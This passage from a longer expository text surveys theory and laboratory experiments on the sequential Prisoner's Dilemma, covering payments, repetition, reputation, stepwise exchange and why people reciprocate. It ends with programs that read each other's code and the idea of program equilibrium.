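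Charness and colleagues ran a harder test with 144 participants in Santa Barbara, whom they selected mainly for high grades or a background in mathematics or science. In their three games, mutual cooperation and mutual defection were typically both equilibria even with adequate payments. Cooperation still rose from 16 to 54 per cent in the first game, from 18 to 68 per cent in the second and from 11 to 43 per cent in the third.

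Cooperation was 18 to 38 percentage points higher when the payments were generous enough to give both players a strict reason to return cooperation than when they left at least one player indifferent. Mutual cooperation was most likely when the two payments were equal. Players responded to what they would receive for cooperating, but the amount they had promised to pay had no significant effect on their own choices.

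After the offers, these players still moved at the same time, so each still had to guess what the other would do. In the first game, payments of 12 and 16 made mutual cooperation worth 44 to one player and 48 to the other, and mutual defection worth 28 and 24 respectively. If the player with 44 had moved first and cooperated, the other would have seen this and could have chosen between 48 for cooperating and 44 for defecting. The first mover would only have needed to believe that its partner preferred 48 to 44. Taking turns might therefore have raised cooperation further, though the experiment didn't test this.

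*Contracting in the trust game* (Bracht, 2010) used the same trust game as the deposit experiment but reversed the direction of the payment, letting the second mover pay the first mover for investing. A payment of 2 covers what the first mover risks, and a payment of 3 leaves the first mover with a profit even if the second mover keeps everything.

When second movers could offer a payment of up to 3, first movers invested 69 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when no payment was possible. But second movers split only 13 per cent of investments, down from 41 per cent. After an offer of 3, first movers invested 93 per cent of the time and second movers shared less than 4 per cent of the time. Both sides seem to have treated the payment as a purchase, after which the second mover owed nothing.

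Buying the first move in this way protects the first mover without making the second mover trustworthy. In the trust game this wastes nothing, because the players' combined payoff is 8 whether or not the second mover shares. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the second mover could buy a cooperative move for between 1 and 4 and then defect, but their combined payoff would be 5 instead of 8.

A smaller payment can still help by lowering the trust threshold. In Bracht's game, investing is worthwhile for the first mover only if at least half of second movers share, but a payment of 1 lowers this to a quarter. When second movers could offer at most 1, 39 per cent of those who offered it and received an investment shared. Investing was therefore profitable on average, although first movers invested only 56 per cent of the time.

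Contracts can also work without anyone having to establish who defected. Suppose both players agree to hand over a quarter of whatever they earn. A second mover who returns cooperation still gets 4, because the two transfers cancel out, while one who defects keeps only 3.75 of its 5. The same contract gives the first mover a reason to cooperate, and a referee would need to check only the players' earnings. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* takes a related approach, using agreements that transfer rewards. Agreements that prescribe actions can be harder to specify or enforce.

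### Playing the game again

Players who expect to meet again can punish each other without a referee. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another round with the same partner. Both cooperate until somebody defects, and from then on both always defect. The second mover, having just seen cooperation, compares 4 in every round with 5 now and 1 in every later round:

4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

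δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/4

A second mover who defects gains 1 in the current round and loses 3 in each later round, so even a modest chance of another round is enough to deter defection. A more forgiving first mover could punish a defection for one round and then cooperate again. The second mover would then lose 3 only once, so δ would have to be at least 1/3.

The lower limit of 1/4 also holds in simultaneous play, but there it applies to both players. In sequential play, the first mover still has no temptation to defect, whatever the value of δ.

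Taking turns also makes cooperation less risky for players who doubt each other. Suppose δ is 1/2 and each player either cooperates conditionally, as above, or always defects. Over the whole game, a player in simultaneous play can expect to earn:

| | Partner cooperates conditionally | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates conditionally** | 8 | 1 |
| **Always defects** | 6 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the partner is a conditional cooperator, cooperating is better when 8p + (1 − p) > 6p + 2(1 − p), or p > 1/3. A first mover in the sequential game faces the same payoffs, except that the 6 becomes 2, because a conditional cooperator who moves second cannot be exploited even once. The first mover should therefore cooperate when 8p + (1 − p) > 2, or p > 1/7. The threshold in a single sequential exchange was 1/4, so the prospect of further rounds makes cooperating first worthwhile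 at a lower probability. The second mover takes no such risk, because it can answer a defection at once.

Ghidoni and Suetens (2022), in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, tested whether this reduction in risk changes what people do. Each of their 540 participants in Valencia played 50 repeated games, either all simultaneous or all sequential. Participants kept the same partner throughout each repeated game, then changed partners within a group of ten. In the sequential version, the software randomly assigned the roles of first and second mover before each repeated game, so everyone played both.

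T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12 in every treatment. R was 32, 40 or 48, and the chance of another round was 0.5 or 0.75, giving six combinations. Ghidoni and Suetens compared first-round choices in the last 20 repeated games, after participants had had time to learn. The third column shows the smallest chance of another round at which mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. The fourth shows how likely a player in simultaneous play must think it is that their partner is cooperative for cooperating to be worthwhile.

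| R | Chance of another round | Smallest chance needed | Belief needed in simultaneous play | Effect of taking turns on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.72 | Cooperation never pays | Little difference, both near 0 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 | Up by about 40 points |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.72 | Up by about 40 points |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.38 | Up by about 40 points |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.27 | No significant difference |
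| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 | Little difference, both near 100 per cent |

In the three middle treatments, the increase was between 38 and 41 percentage points. Cooperation could be an equilibrium in these treatments, but a player in simultaneous play would need a good deal of confidence to try it. Taking turns did not sustain cooperation where it could not be an equilibrium, and where cooperation was already safe, it had little room to increase. The differences took time to appear. In all five treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, it became more common over the 50 games when players took turns, while in simultaneous play it grew only in the two safest.

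The result fits the theory well, but not perfectly. If everyone cared only about money and knew that everyone else did too, then in the last five treatments first movers would be certain of a cooperative reply and all players would cooperate. The share of second movers who returned cooperation actually ranged from 44 to 95 per cent across the six treatments. In the treatment where returning cooperation could not pay, a few people made most of the cooperative replies. In the most favourable treatments, a few people made most of the defections, although defecting cost them money.

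First movers cooperated more often in groups where cooperating had been more profitable, but the change was gradual, with no jump at the break-even point. Some conditional cooperators may also have disliked the risk of going first. In the treatment where cooperation could not be profitable, of the 18 people who usually returned cooperation, 14 cooperated less often as first movers than would have been best for them, but the sample is too small to establish whether they disliked the risk.

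Ghidoni and Suetens mention an experiment by Kartal and Müller (2021) in which taking turns raised cooperation by about 20 points, even though selfish players could not have sustained cooperation. Enough players who like to return cooperation may partly make up for a short future. Such players would also matter in one-shot games, where the effect of taking turns seems to depend on the payoffs and on who is playing.

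### Reputation when the end is known

If both players know which round is the last and know each other to be selfish, backward induction rules out cooperation. According to *Explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma game*, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that two selfish players can cooperate until the last few rounds if there is some doubt about whether a player is a rational egoist.

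Suppose the sequential game is played for two rounds with the usual payoffs, and the first mover believes that 30 per cent of second movers are conditional cooperators and the rest are selfish. That is above the trust threshold of 25 per cent, so the first mover will cooperate in the second round unless the second mover cheated in the first. A selfish second mover who cheats in the first round gets 5 and then 1, a total of 6. One who waits until the second round to cheat gets 4 and then 5, a total of 9. A selfish second mover therefore returns cooperation in the first round, as a conditional cooperator would.

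If only 10 per cent of second movers are conditional cooperators, the first mover would defect in a single exchange, but over two rounds there is an equilibrium in which it begins by cooperating. Selfish second movers return cooperation in the first round one time in three. Together with the conditional cooperators, that makes 40 per cent of second movers, which is enough for the first mover to cooperate. A quarter of those who returned cooperation are conditional cooperators, so the first mover is indifferent between cooperating and defecting in the second round. It cooperates one time in four, which is just often enough to make it worthwhile for a selfish second mover to cooperate in the first round.

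With two rounds, the first mover needs just over 1/16 of partners to be honest, and each further round divides this threshold by four. Over ten rounds, one honest partner in a million would be enough in theory. People surely don't calculate this finely, but James Andreoni and John Miller concluded in 1993 that behaviour in their finitely repeated games was largely consistent with this kind of explanation. The "imitators" in Cox and colleagues' experiment also fit it, since they returned cooperation for a while and then stopped for good.

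A second mover who keeps returning cooperation may be honest or may be waiting for the last round to defect. An experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens (2012), which Ghidoni and Suetens mention, helps to distinguish the two by letting players in a repeated sequential game make their strategy depend on whether the current round is the last. A second mover who returns cooperation only when another round will follow is protecting its reputation, while one who also returns it in the last round must have some other reason.

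### Dividing the exchange into steps

Players who expect to deal only once can create something like a repeated game by dividing the exchange into steps. A supplier might deliver a tenth of the goods and wait for a tenth of the price before delivering the next tenth. With n equal steps, if the players stop cooperating after any defection, the first mover risks only (P − S)/n = 1/n at each step, and the second mover gains only (T − R)/n = 1/n by cheating at the last step.

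As long as the second mover expects cooperation to continue, it has a reason to cheat only at the last step. With seven steps, for example, cheating at the sixth would gain it 1/7 but lose it 3/7 at the seventh.

Suppose cheating bothers the second mover by a fixed amount worth 0.15, however small the gain. In a single exchange, this is far too little to outweigh a gain of 1. If the exchange is split into seven equal steps, cheating at the last step gains only 1/7, or about 0.143, so the second mover stays honest to the end. With six steps, the last gain would be about 0.167, and the second mover would cheat.

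Without a dislike of cheating, dividing the exchange into small steps doesn't help players who know each other to be selfish. Even with a thousand steps, the second mover gains 0.001 by cheating at the last one. The first mover foresees this and won't take that step, and the same reasoning then rules out each earlier step. The dislike must also stay the same size however small the gain. A player whose discomfort shrinks in proportion to the gain will cheat at the last step, no matter how small it is.

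First movers don't usually know how much a partner dislikes cheating. Suppose the dislike varies evenly from 0 to 0.5 across the population. If cheating in a single exchange gains 1, nobody would resist it. If the exchange is split into three equal steps, cheating at the last step gains only 1/3, and a third of people would resist it. The trust threshold stays at 1/4 when all the payoffs shrink together, so a one-third chance that the partner will resist is enough for the first mover to cooperate at the last step.

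The steps don't have to be equal. Only the last one has to be small. The earlier ones can be larger because the second mover still has later steps to lose. If the second mover's dislike of cheating is 0.15, three steps containing 36, 50 and 14 per cent of the exchange are enough. Cheating at the second step would gain the second mover 0.50, but it would lose 0.42 at the third and incur the 0.15 as well. With fewer steps, though, the first mover has to risk half of the exchange at once.

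Some exchanges can't be split into small steps. Half a rescue from the desert is of little use to the hitchhiker, and Hume's farmers can't take turns row by row because one field is ripe today and the other won't be until tomorrow. Arranging each step may also lower a player's payoff. If each step lowered it by about 0.43, seven steps would use up that player's whole gain of 3.

How to divide the stakes also depends on what the players want to learn about each other. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, studied a Prisoner's Dilemma played twice, with fixed total stakes that could fall mostly in either round. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, let the players choose the division themselves. A small first round lets players learn about a partner while risking little, but if it is too small, a selfish player gives up little by cooperating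 until the larger round.

This is a serious limitation when the players take turns. Suppose a selfish second mover expects the first mover to trust it in the second round if it cooperates in the first, but not otherwise. With the usual payoffs, it will cheat in the first round only if that round has more than four fifths of the total stakes. A smaller first round protects the first mover's money but doesn't expose a selfish second mover, who waits until the second round to cheat.

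## How people behave as first and second movers

Backward induction predicts mutual defection when selfish strangers play a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma once, without deposits or payments. In experiments, though, about 30 to 60 per cent of second movers return cooperation, depending on the payoffs, and a similar share of first movers risk cooperating.

Most of these experiments use the strategy method, which the economist Reinhard Selten described in 1967. Second movers state in advance what they will do if their partner cooperates and if their partner defects. The experimenter then pairs people up, assigns roles at random and pays them according to the choices that apply. Any choice might count, so people have a reason to take each one seriously. The method also lets everyone play both roles, and it shows how a second mover would respond to cooperation even when the partner defects.

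When second movers are asked in advance how they would respond to each possible first move, they may treat an imagined kindness differently from a real one. Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, cite a comparison by Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness, who found no significant difference in conditional cooperation between this method and having second movers respond to an actual move. Other researchers have found differences in other games.

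### Whether the order of moves matters

A selfish player defects whatever the partner does, so learning the partner's move shouldn't affect the choice. But in *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) found that many people defected when they knew the other player's move, whether it was to defect or cooperate, and cooperated when they didn't know it. This violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that someone who would make the same choice whatever the outcome of an uncertain event should also make that choice before knowing the outcome. Shafir and Tversky attribute the violation to people often failing to think through each possibility when they face uncertainty.

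Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2013), in *Evidential equilibria*, suggest that people treat their own choice as evidence of what others will do. A player who doesn't yet know the partner's move can take their own cooperation as a sign that the partner is cooperating too, much as in the argument about replicas. Once the player knows the partner's move, their own choice is no longer evidence about it. If most people thought like this, second movers who had seen cooperation would cooperate less often than players in the simultaneous game.

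Hayashi, Ostrom and colleagues (1999), in *Reciprocity, Trust, and the Sense of Control*, give a reason to expect the opposite. They argue that many people treat the Prisoner's Dilemma as an assurance game, in Sen's sense, and match the move they see or expect from their partner. In simultaneous play, they need grounds to expect cooperation. These may be general trust in people or a sense of control, the feeling that their own choice can influence their partner's. That feeling is an illusion in simultaneous play, but a first mover really can influence the partner's choice.

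Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, had the same 150 Californian students play every role. The students first played six simultaneous games, then chose as first and second movers in the same games, and learned the results only at the end. In three of the games, T was 7, P was 2 and S was 1, and only R changed. In a fourth, the payoffs were five times those of the game with the middle value of R. The table shows the percentage who cooperated in each role.

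| R | Simultaneous | First mover | Second mover, after cooperation | Second mover, after defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 34 | 30 | 6 |
| 4 | 36 | 45 | 39 | 5 |
| 6 | 50 | 52 | 57 | 4 |
| 20 (all payoffs × 5) | 30 | 39 | 37 | 3 |

Second movers who knew that their partner had cooperated cooperated slightly more than they had in simultaneous play, and the difference was statistically significant over all six games. Some people may well have switched from cooperation to defection when they learned that their partner had cooperated, as Shafir and Tversky described, but more switched from defection to cooperation. First movers also cooperated more than they had in simultaneous play. But everyone played the simultaneous games first, so practice could explain some of the change.

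The difference was much larger in two games with unequal rewards. In one, mutual cooperation paid one player 6 and the other only 4. The players who stood to get 6 cooperated 36 per cent of the time in simultaneous play, but 57 per cent of the time as second movers after a cooperative first move. In the version with payoffs five times as large, the figures were 23 and 57 per cent. These players had reason to worry in the simultaneous game, because partners who could get only 4 cooperated 24 per cent of the time. Many seem to have been willing to cooperate but afraid of doing so alone, and seeing the partner's move removed that fear.

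Schneider and Shields also mention an experiment by Ahn and colleagues (2007) with three other payoff tables. In each, people were more likely to cooperate after seeing the first mover cooperate than when both players moved simultaneously.

### How the temptation changes the reply

A larger temptation does not change the trust threshold, but it can make second movers less willing to return cooperation, as Clark and Sefton showed in 2001. Players in separate groups played the game ten times, each time with a new partner, and the groups facing twice the temptation returned cooperation significantly less often. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022) point out in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* that, with the temptation doubled, mutual cooperation no longer gave the pair the highest total, so some second movers may have seen less point in it.

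Gächter and colleagues tested whether the same person would change their reply across games. In their online experiment, 106 people in the United States completed eight sequential games in which R was always 500 and mutual cooperation always gave the highest total. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) reports the same data and a repetition with 143 students at the University of Nottingham. The last two columns show the percentage of people who chose conditional cooperation.

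| T | P | S | Trust threshold (%) | Online sample | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 27 | 35.8 | 37.8 |
| 600 | 200 | 20 | 38 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 27 | 33.0 | 28.0 |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 38 | 38.7 | 32.9 |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | 69 | 44.3 | 36.4 |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | 78 | 48.1 | 48.3 |
| 800 | 400 | 180 | 69 | 27.4 | 32.2 |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | 78 | 34.9 | 38.5 |

Raising T from 600 to 800 lowered conditional cooperation in every comparison, by 3 to 17 percentage points. Lowering S raised it every time, by 4 to 12 points, apparently because people are less willing to cheat someone who will be left with very little. Some of these differences are not statistically significant on their own.

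A lower S is still worse for the first mover, because it also raises the trust threshold, by about 10 points in these games. Second movers were most willing to return cooperation in the game with the highest threshold, 78 per cent, where first movers needed the most confidence to cooperate.

More than 70 per cent of people in each sample changed strategy at least once across the eight games. In the online sample, 13 per cent chose conditional cooperation every time and the rest of those who never changed, another 13 per cent, always defected. Among the students, 10 per cent always chose conditional cooperation and 19 per cent always defected.

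A simple model explains most of this switching. Suppose that a second mover who is ahead of the first mover gives weight w to the first mover's payoff and 1 − w to its own. After a cooperative first move, cooperating is worth R and defecting is worth (1 − w)T + wS, so it cooperates when

w > (T − R)/(T − S)

With payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, w has to be above 1/5 for the second mover to return cooperation. Ben, who counted the 5 from betrayal as 3, behaves as if his w were 0.4. If T rose to 7, betrayal would be worth 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 to him, more than the 4 from cooperating, and he would defect even though he cared about his partner as much as before.

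Selfish people who sometimes make mistakes would produce a similar pattern, since they would make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. To separate the two explanations, Baader and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which 97 second movers each played 64 games. For 70 of the second movers, they could estimate the weight each put on the first mover's payoff. These weights averaged 0.41, almost the same as Ben's, and 64 of the 70 were significantly above zero. A model with selfish preferences and random errors correctly predicted 80 per cent of their choices, and adding the weight raised this to 89 per cent. Only 6 of the 97 cooperated in every game, and 12 always did whatever paid them most.

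### Recognising a trustworthy partner

In the earlier arithmetic of signals, trustworthiness was a trait that some second movers have and others lack. That works for a single set of payoffs, but if the payoffs vary, a first mover needs to know how much temptation a partner can resist to judge whether the partner is trustworthy.

Suppose the weights w in a population are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, which is close to the average and spread that Baader and colleagues found. With T = 5, three quarters of second movers return cooperation. With T = 10, only the quarter with w above 0.6 do. The trust threshold is 1/4 in both cases, so a first mover who knows nothing about its partner should cooperate in the first game and is indifferent in the second. If the first mover learns that its partner returned cooperation when T was 5, the chance that the partner will also do so when T is 10 rises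 to one in three. This is above the threshold, so the first mover should now cooperate in the second game too, even though two out of three such partners will defect.

A record of resisting a large temptation is much more informative than a record of resisting a small one. In this model, anyone who returned cooperation when T was 10 will also return it when T is 5. Real people are less consistent, but a reference from a job where stealing was easy should still count for more than one from a job where there was nothing to steal.

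Conditional cooperation carries over between situations to some extent. Gächter and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 in which people who cooperated conditionally in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma also tended to do so when contributing to a common fund. Another study asked people three times over five months for their strategy in such a fund, and half gave the same answer each time. But when Brosig and colleagues had the same people play similar sequential dilemmas three times within three months, conditional cooperation declined. Baader and colleagues suggest that people's underlying concern for others is stable but leads to different behaviour when the payoffs change.

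First movers seem to predict quite accurately how second movers as a group will respond to temptation, even though people are only slightly better than chance at picking out the cooperators among strangers. In the laboratory experiment, some of the 64 games were not dilemmas, because defecting on a cooperator paid only 400 and cooperating paid 500. First movers expected 85 per cent of second movers to cooperate in those games, and 97 per cent did. When defecting paid 1,000, they expected 24 per cent to cooperate, and 20 per cent did. Across all the games, their average forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the actual replies.

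### What first movers expect of others

In *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2011) studied where individual first movers' expectations come from. Their 160 participants in London played a single game with T = 17, R = 14, P = 10 and S = 7, choosing as second movers before choosing as first movers. The researchers treated every second mover as defecting in response to defection, since 94 to 96 per cent had done so in three earlier experiments.

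Most people made the same choice in both roles. Of the 160 participants, 60 cooperated in both and 55 defected in both, a total of 72 per cent. If the two choices were unrelated, only about half of the participants would have made the same choice twice.

This is odd, because fear matters to the first mover and greed to the second, and there is no obvious reason for greedy people to be more fearful. Some theories of fairness predict the opposite. A person who dislikes inequality will return cooperation, to avoid ending up ahead, but will be more reluctant than a selfish person to cooperate first, because being cheated would leave them behind.

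Blanco and colleagues suspected that people's beliefs explained the link. They asked 60 participants to guess, for money, how many of the nine others in the room would return cooperation. Those who then cooperated as first movers had guessed 6.2 on average, compared with 2.7 for those who defected. Given their guesses, 50 of the 60 made the choice that maximised their expected payoff. The other ten all defected when cooperating would have paid more on average, but six of them had guessed exactly four out of nine, barely above the trust threshold of 3/7.

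People's guesses were biased towards their own conduct, which psychologists call the consensus effect. Those who would return cooperation expected many others to do so, while those who wouldn't return it expected few others to. On this account, greedy people seem fearful as first movers because they expect to meet others like themselves.

Blanco and colleagues tested whether beliefs were the whole explanation by telling another 60 participants the true number of cooperators among the nine others. Thirty-eight of the 60 made the first move that paid best on average. Controlling for this number of cooperators, people who returned cooperation as second movers were still more likely to cooperate as first movers, though this was significant only at the 10 per cent level. A general willingness to cooperate may therefore play some part, but the evidence for beliefs is stronger.

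Miettinen and colleagues found a similar pattern among 96 Zurich students who played in 2003. On average, the students expected 49 per cent of second movers to return cooperation, and 47 per cent did. But conditional cooperators expected 67 per cent, while those who always defected as second movers expected 35 per cent. As first movers, 92 per cent of the conditional cooperators cooperated, compared with 29 per cent of the other group.

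The consensus effect can be reasonable, because a person who knows nothing about the others can count their own choice as a sample of one. If every possible share of cooperators seemed equally likely beforehand, someone who would return cooperation should estimate the share at two thirds, and someone who would not should estimate it at one third. These figures are close to the averages in Zurich, although people there presumably had other information. The formula that Miettinen and colleagues fitted to the stated beliefs gave the true rate about twice as much weight as the person's own behaviour, with a smaller allowance for optimism.

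Whether projection prevents cooperation depends on the trust threshold. In the London game the threshold is 43 per cent, so cooperators, who expect two thirds of second movers to reciprocate, should cooperate as first movers, while cheats, who expect one third to do so, should not. With payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, the threshold is 25 per cent, so even cheats with the same estimate should cooperate as first movers.

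Asking people to predict what others will do can also raise cooperation. In a group of 40 who made no forecast before choosing, 27.5 per cent cooperated as first movers, although 55 per cent would have returned cooperation. Among those who had to make a forecast before choosing, 55 per cent cooperated as first movers. Many of the 40 may have thought of the risk that the second mover would defect without considering how likely it was.

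### Six explanations of the same choices

Miettinen and colleagues compared six theories of what people want by counting how many participants made choices that fitted each theory, given what those participants expected others to do.

| What the theory assumes people care about | Participants it fits |
|---|---|
| Their own expected payoff | 28% |
| The other player's payoff as well, whatever happens | 44% |
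| Avoiding inequality, above all being behind | 60% |
| The other player's payoff, depending on who is ahead | 82% |
| The same, and whether the other player has behaved badly | 83% |
| What would happen if others acted on the same principle | 83% |

Few people made the choices that pure selfishness predicts in both roles. As second movers, 47 per cent always defected, but many of them did not make the first move that would have earned them the most given their own forecasts of what others would do.

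The last theory, *Homo moralis*, is based on Kant's rule that one should act only on a principle that one could will everyone to follow. The people it describes also care about their own payoffs. When a referee draws the order of moves, two players who both plan to cooperate as first mover and return cooperation as second mover do better than two who share any plan that begins with defection. Someone who gives enough weight to how a plan would do if both players followed it will cooperate in both roles, as conditional cooperators in Zurich usually did.

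Counting hits favours flexible theories, since a theory that allowed any behaviour would fit everyone. Miettinen and colleagues therefore also subtracted from each theory's hit rate a measure of how much behaviour it permits, and in separate comparisons they penalised theories with more adjustable parameters. The theories in the fourth and fifth rows of the table were usually among the best, but *Homo moralis* or inequality aversion did better in some comparisons. With 96 people making three choices each, the data can rule out simple selfishness as a general account but do little to show which of the leading theories is best.

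Schneider and Shields conclude more definitely in favour of inequality aversion. In their simultaneous games, players who would get 4 from mutual cooperation cooperated 37 per cent of the time when the partner would also get 4, but only 24 per cent when the partner would get 6. Among second movers who had seen their partner cooperate, the rates were much closer, at 37 and 35 per cent. Inequality mattered less once players knew the partner's move, so some of the reluctance in simultaneous play may have come from doubt about whether the partner would cooperate.

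### Replying to intentions

A second mover might also care about why the first mover cooperated. In Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger's 2004 theory of sequential reciprocity, people like to be kind to those who have been kind to them and unkind to those who have been unkind. How kind a move is depends on what the person making it expected to happen.

Let b be the probability of a cooperative reply that the second mover thinks the first mover had in mind. By cooperating, the first mover then meant to give the second 4b + 5(1 − b) = 5 − b. Defecting would have given the second mover 1. The theory measures kindness from the midpoint between these two amounts, so the kindness of cooperating is

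(5 − b − 1)/2 = 2 − b/2

The second mover can in turn give the first mover 4 or 0, which is 2 above or below the midpoint. If Y measures how much the second mover cares about reciprocity, cooperating is better when

4 + 2Y(2 − b/2) > 5 − 2Y(2 − b/2)

Y > 1/(8 − 2b)

If the second mover thinks the first was sure of a cooperative reply (b = 1), Y has to be above 1/6 for the second mover to cooperate. If the second mover thinks the first expected to be cheated and cooperated anyway (b = 0), the threshold falls to 1/8. Cooperating in the expectation of a return counts as slightly less generous, but still kind. Defecting is unkind, so after a defection both reciprocity and self-interest give the second mover reason to defect, which fits the very low rates of cooperation with defectors.

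Dhaene and Bouckaert (2010), in *Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games*, tested the theory of sequential reciprocity in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma and a small bargaining game. They asked participants what they expected the other player to do and what they thought that player expected of them. In both games, about 80 per cent of first movers chose a move consistent with maximising their own payoff, with reciprocity, or with both. Nearly all the rest were kinder than the theory allows. Second movers behaved as the theory predicts, but this is weak evidence for it, because the theory lets people care about reciprocity to any degree and so can account for either reply to a cooperative move.

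Baader and colleagues ran a more demanding test of whether second movers reward kindness. If they do, they should be more willing to return cooperation when P is low, because the first mover has then offered them a bigger improvement. If R is 500 and the first mover is sure of a cooperative reply, the kindness of cooperating is 200 when P is 100 but only 50 when P is 400. Yet the weight that second movers gave to the first mover's payoff hardly depended on P. It varied significantly for only 4 of the 68 people who could be tested, at a significance level where chance alone would produce about seven.

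Each person made only 16 choices at each value of P, so the test could miss small effects, but the eight-game experiments gave similar results. With T at 600 and S very low, doubling P from 200 to 400 should have made cooperation seem less kind, yet conditional cooperation rose slightly in both samples. Second movers who return cooperation seem to do so mainly because they are reluctant to leave the first mover badly off, and less, if at all, to repay a kindness. A first mover who cooperates out of generosity can therefore expect much the same reply as one who cooperates after working out that the odds are good.

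### Whether trusting paid

A few second movers cooperate even when the first mover defects, so comparing the rate of cooperative replies with the trust threshold is not enough to show whether trusting raised a first mover's earnings. The last two columns of the table therefore include what a first mover would gain by exploiting these second movers.

| Game | Trust threshold | Cooperative replies | First movers who cooperated | Average from cooperating | Average from defecting |
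|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanco and colleagues | 43% | 54% | 49% | 10.8 | 10.0 |
| Schneider and Shields, R = 3 | 50% | 30% | 34% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Schneider and Shields, R = 4 | 33% | 39% | 45% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Schneider and Shields, R = 6 | 20% | 57% | 52% | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Schneider and Shields, R = 20 | 33% | 37% | 39% | 10.5 | 10.7 |

Trusting the second mover earned clearly more than defecting in one of these games, modestly more in another and no more when R was 3. In the remaining two, second movers returned cooperation often enough to pass the threshold, but 3 to 5 per cent of them cooperated even with defectors, and the gain from exploiting them was just enough to cancel the advantage of trusting.

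In the eight-game experiments, trusting never had a higher expected payoff than defecting when P was 400. At most about 60 per cent of people would have returned cooperation, even counting the unconditional cooperators, which was below the thresholds of 69 and 78 per cent. When P was 200, a rough calculation from the average share of each strategy suggests that trusting had the higher expected payoff if T was 600 but not if T was 800. The larger temptation made fewer second movers return cooperation and raised a first mover's payoff from defecting against the 10 to 17 per cent who would cooperate with a defector.

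First movers responded to these differences less than they would have if they cared only about money and knew the odds. In Schneider and Shields's experiment, a third of them cooperated when R was 3, although doing so lost money on average. Nearly half defected when R was 6, when cooperating would have earned them about 75 per cent more. Projection could explain the first group, if most of them were people who would have returned cooperation themselves. It explains the second group poorly. The threshold was only 20 per cent, and in the Zurich experiment even people who always defected expected about a third of others to return cooperation. Some of the first movers who defected when R was 6 probably gave up the higher average earnings because they disliked the risk or the thought of being cheated.

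## Programs that can read each other

People who go first have to guess how their partner will reply. If the partner is a computer program, the first mover may be able to read its code and find out. Ken Binmore doubted that people can read one another well enough to recognise a sincere resolution. He suggested studying games between players who each wear on their forehead a number encoding the program they follow. J. V. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) applied the idea to a single simultaneous game in which each program receives the other's code as data before moving.

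A program that can read its opponent's code can run that code to see what the opponent does before choosing its own move. This fails if the opponent works in the same way, because the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end, so neither ever moves. Ann and Ben faced the same regress when each had to guess what the other was guessing.

A selfish program can avoid the loop by defecting without reading its opponent's code, since defection gives it a payoff 1 higher whatever the opponent does. Only programs that cooperate conditionally need to predict the opponent's move, and several researchers have found ways for such programs to reach a decision.

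### Escaping the loop

Nigel Howard, who published his theory of "metagames" in 1971, was probably the first to study these strategies systematically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he avoided circularity by arranging games in levels. The bottom level is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. On the next level, one player, say Ben, chooses a rule for responding to Ann's move. Like any second mover, he has four rules to choose from: always cooperate, always defect, imitate her move or do the opposite. On the level above that, Ann chooses a rule for responding to Ben's rule. She has 16 options, because she can cooperate or defect against each of his four.

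On this third level, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Ben imitates, and Ann cooperates if he imitates and defects otherwise, so both get 4. Ben would get 1 by always defecting and 0 by following either of the other two rules. Ann would get 1 by defecting against imitation, because Ben would defect too.

Ann's rule depends on Ben's rule, but Ben's depends only on Ann's move, so the rules are not circular. But the theory doesn't specify which player should imitate the other, or how many levels of rules to use. The Encyclopedia also asks why either player should expect the other to follow a rule when the other could gain by ignoring it. A player can expect a program to follow its rule if nobody can change its code before it moves.

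J. V. Howard's own solution was a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The program has to recognise its own code, but it doesn't have to simulate anything. A program can't contain a full copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on, so Howard's program consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. To recognise identical code, it checks that the opponent's code is the quoted text twice over, first without quotation marks and then with them.

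Suppose five of these programs and five that always defect all play one another once. With the payoffs used here, each defector gets 1 from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each self-recognising program gets 4 from each of its four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 21. If everyone used the self-recognising program, every game would end in mutual cooperation, and a small group of invaders would do badly.

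In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz presented this kind of solution as a "program equilibrium" between the programs' owners. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) explains that treating the owners as the players makes the problem an ordinary game. Alice and Bob each submit a program and receive whatever it earns. If both submit the self-recognising program, both get 4. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1.

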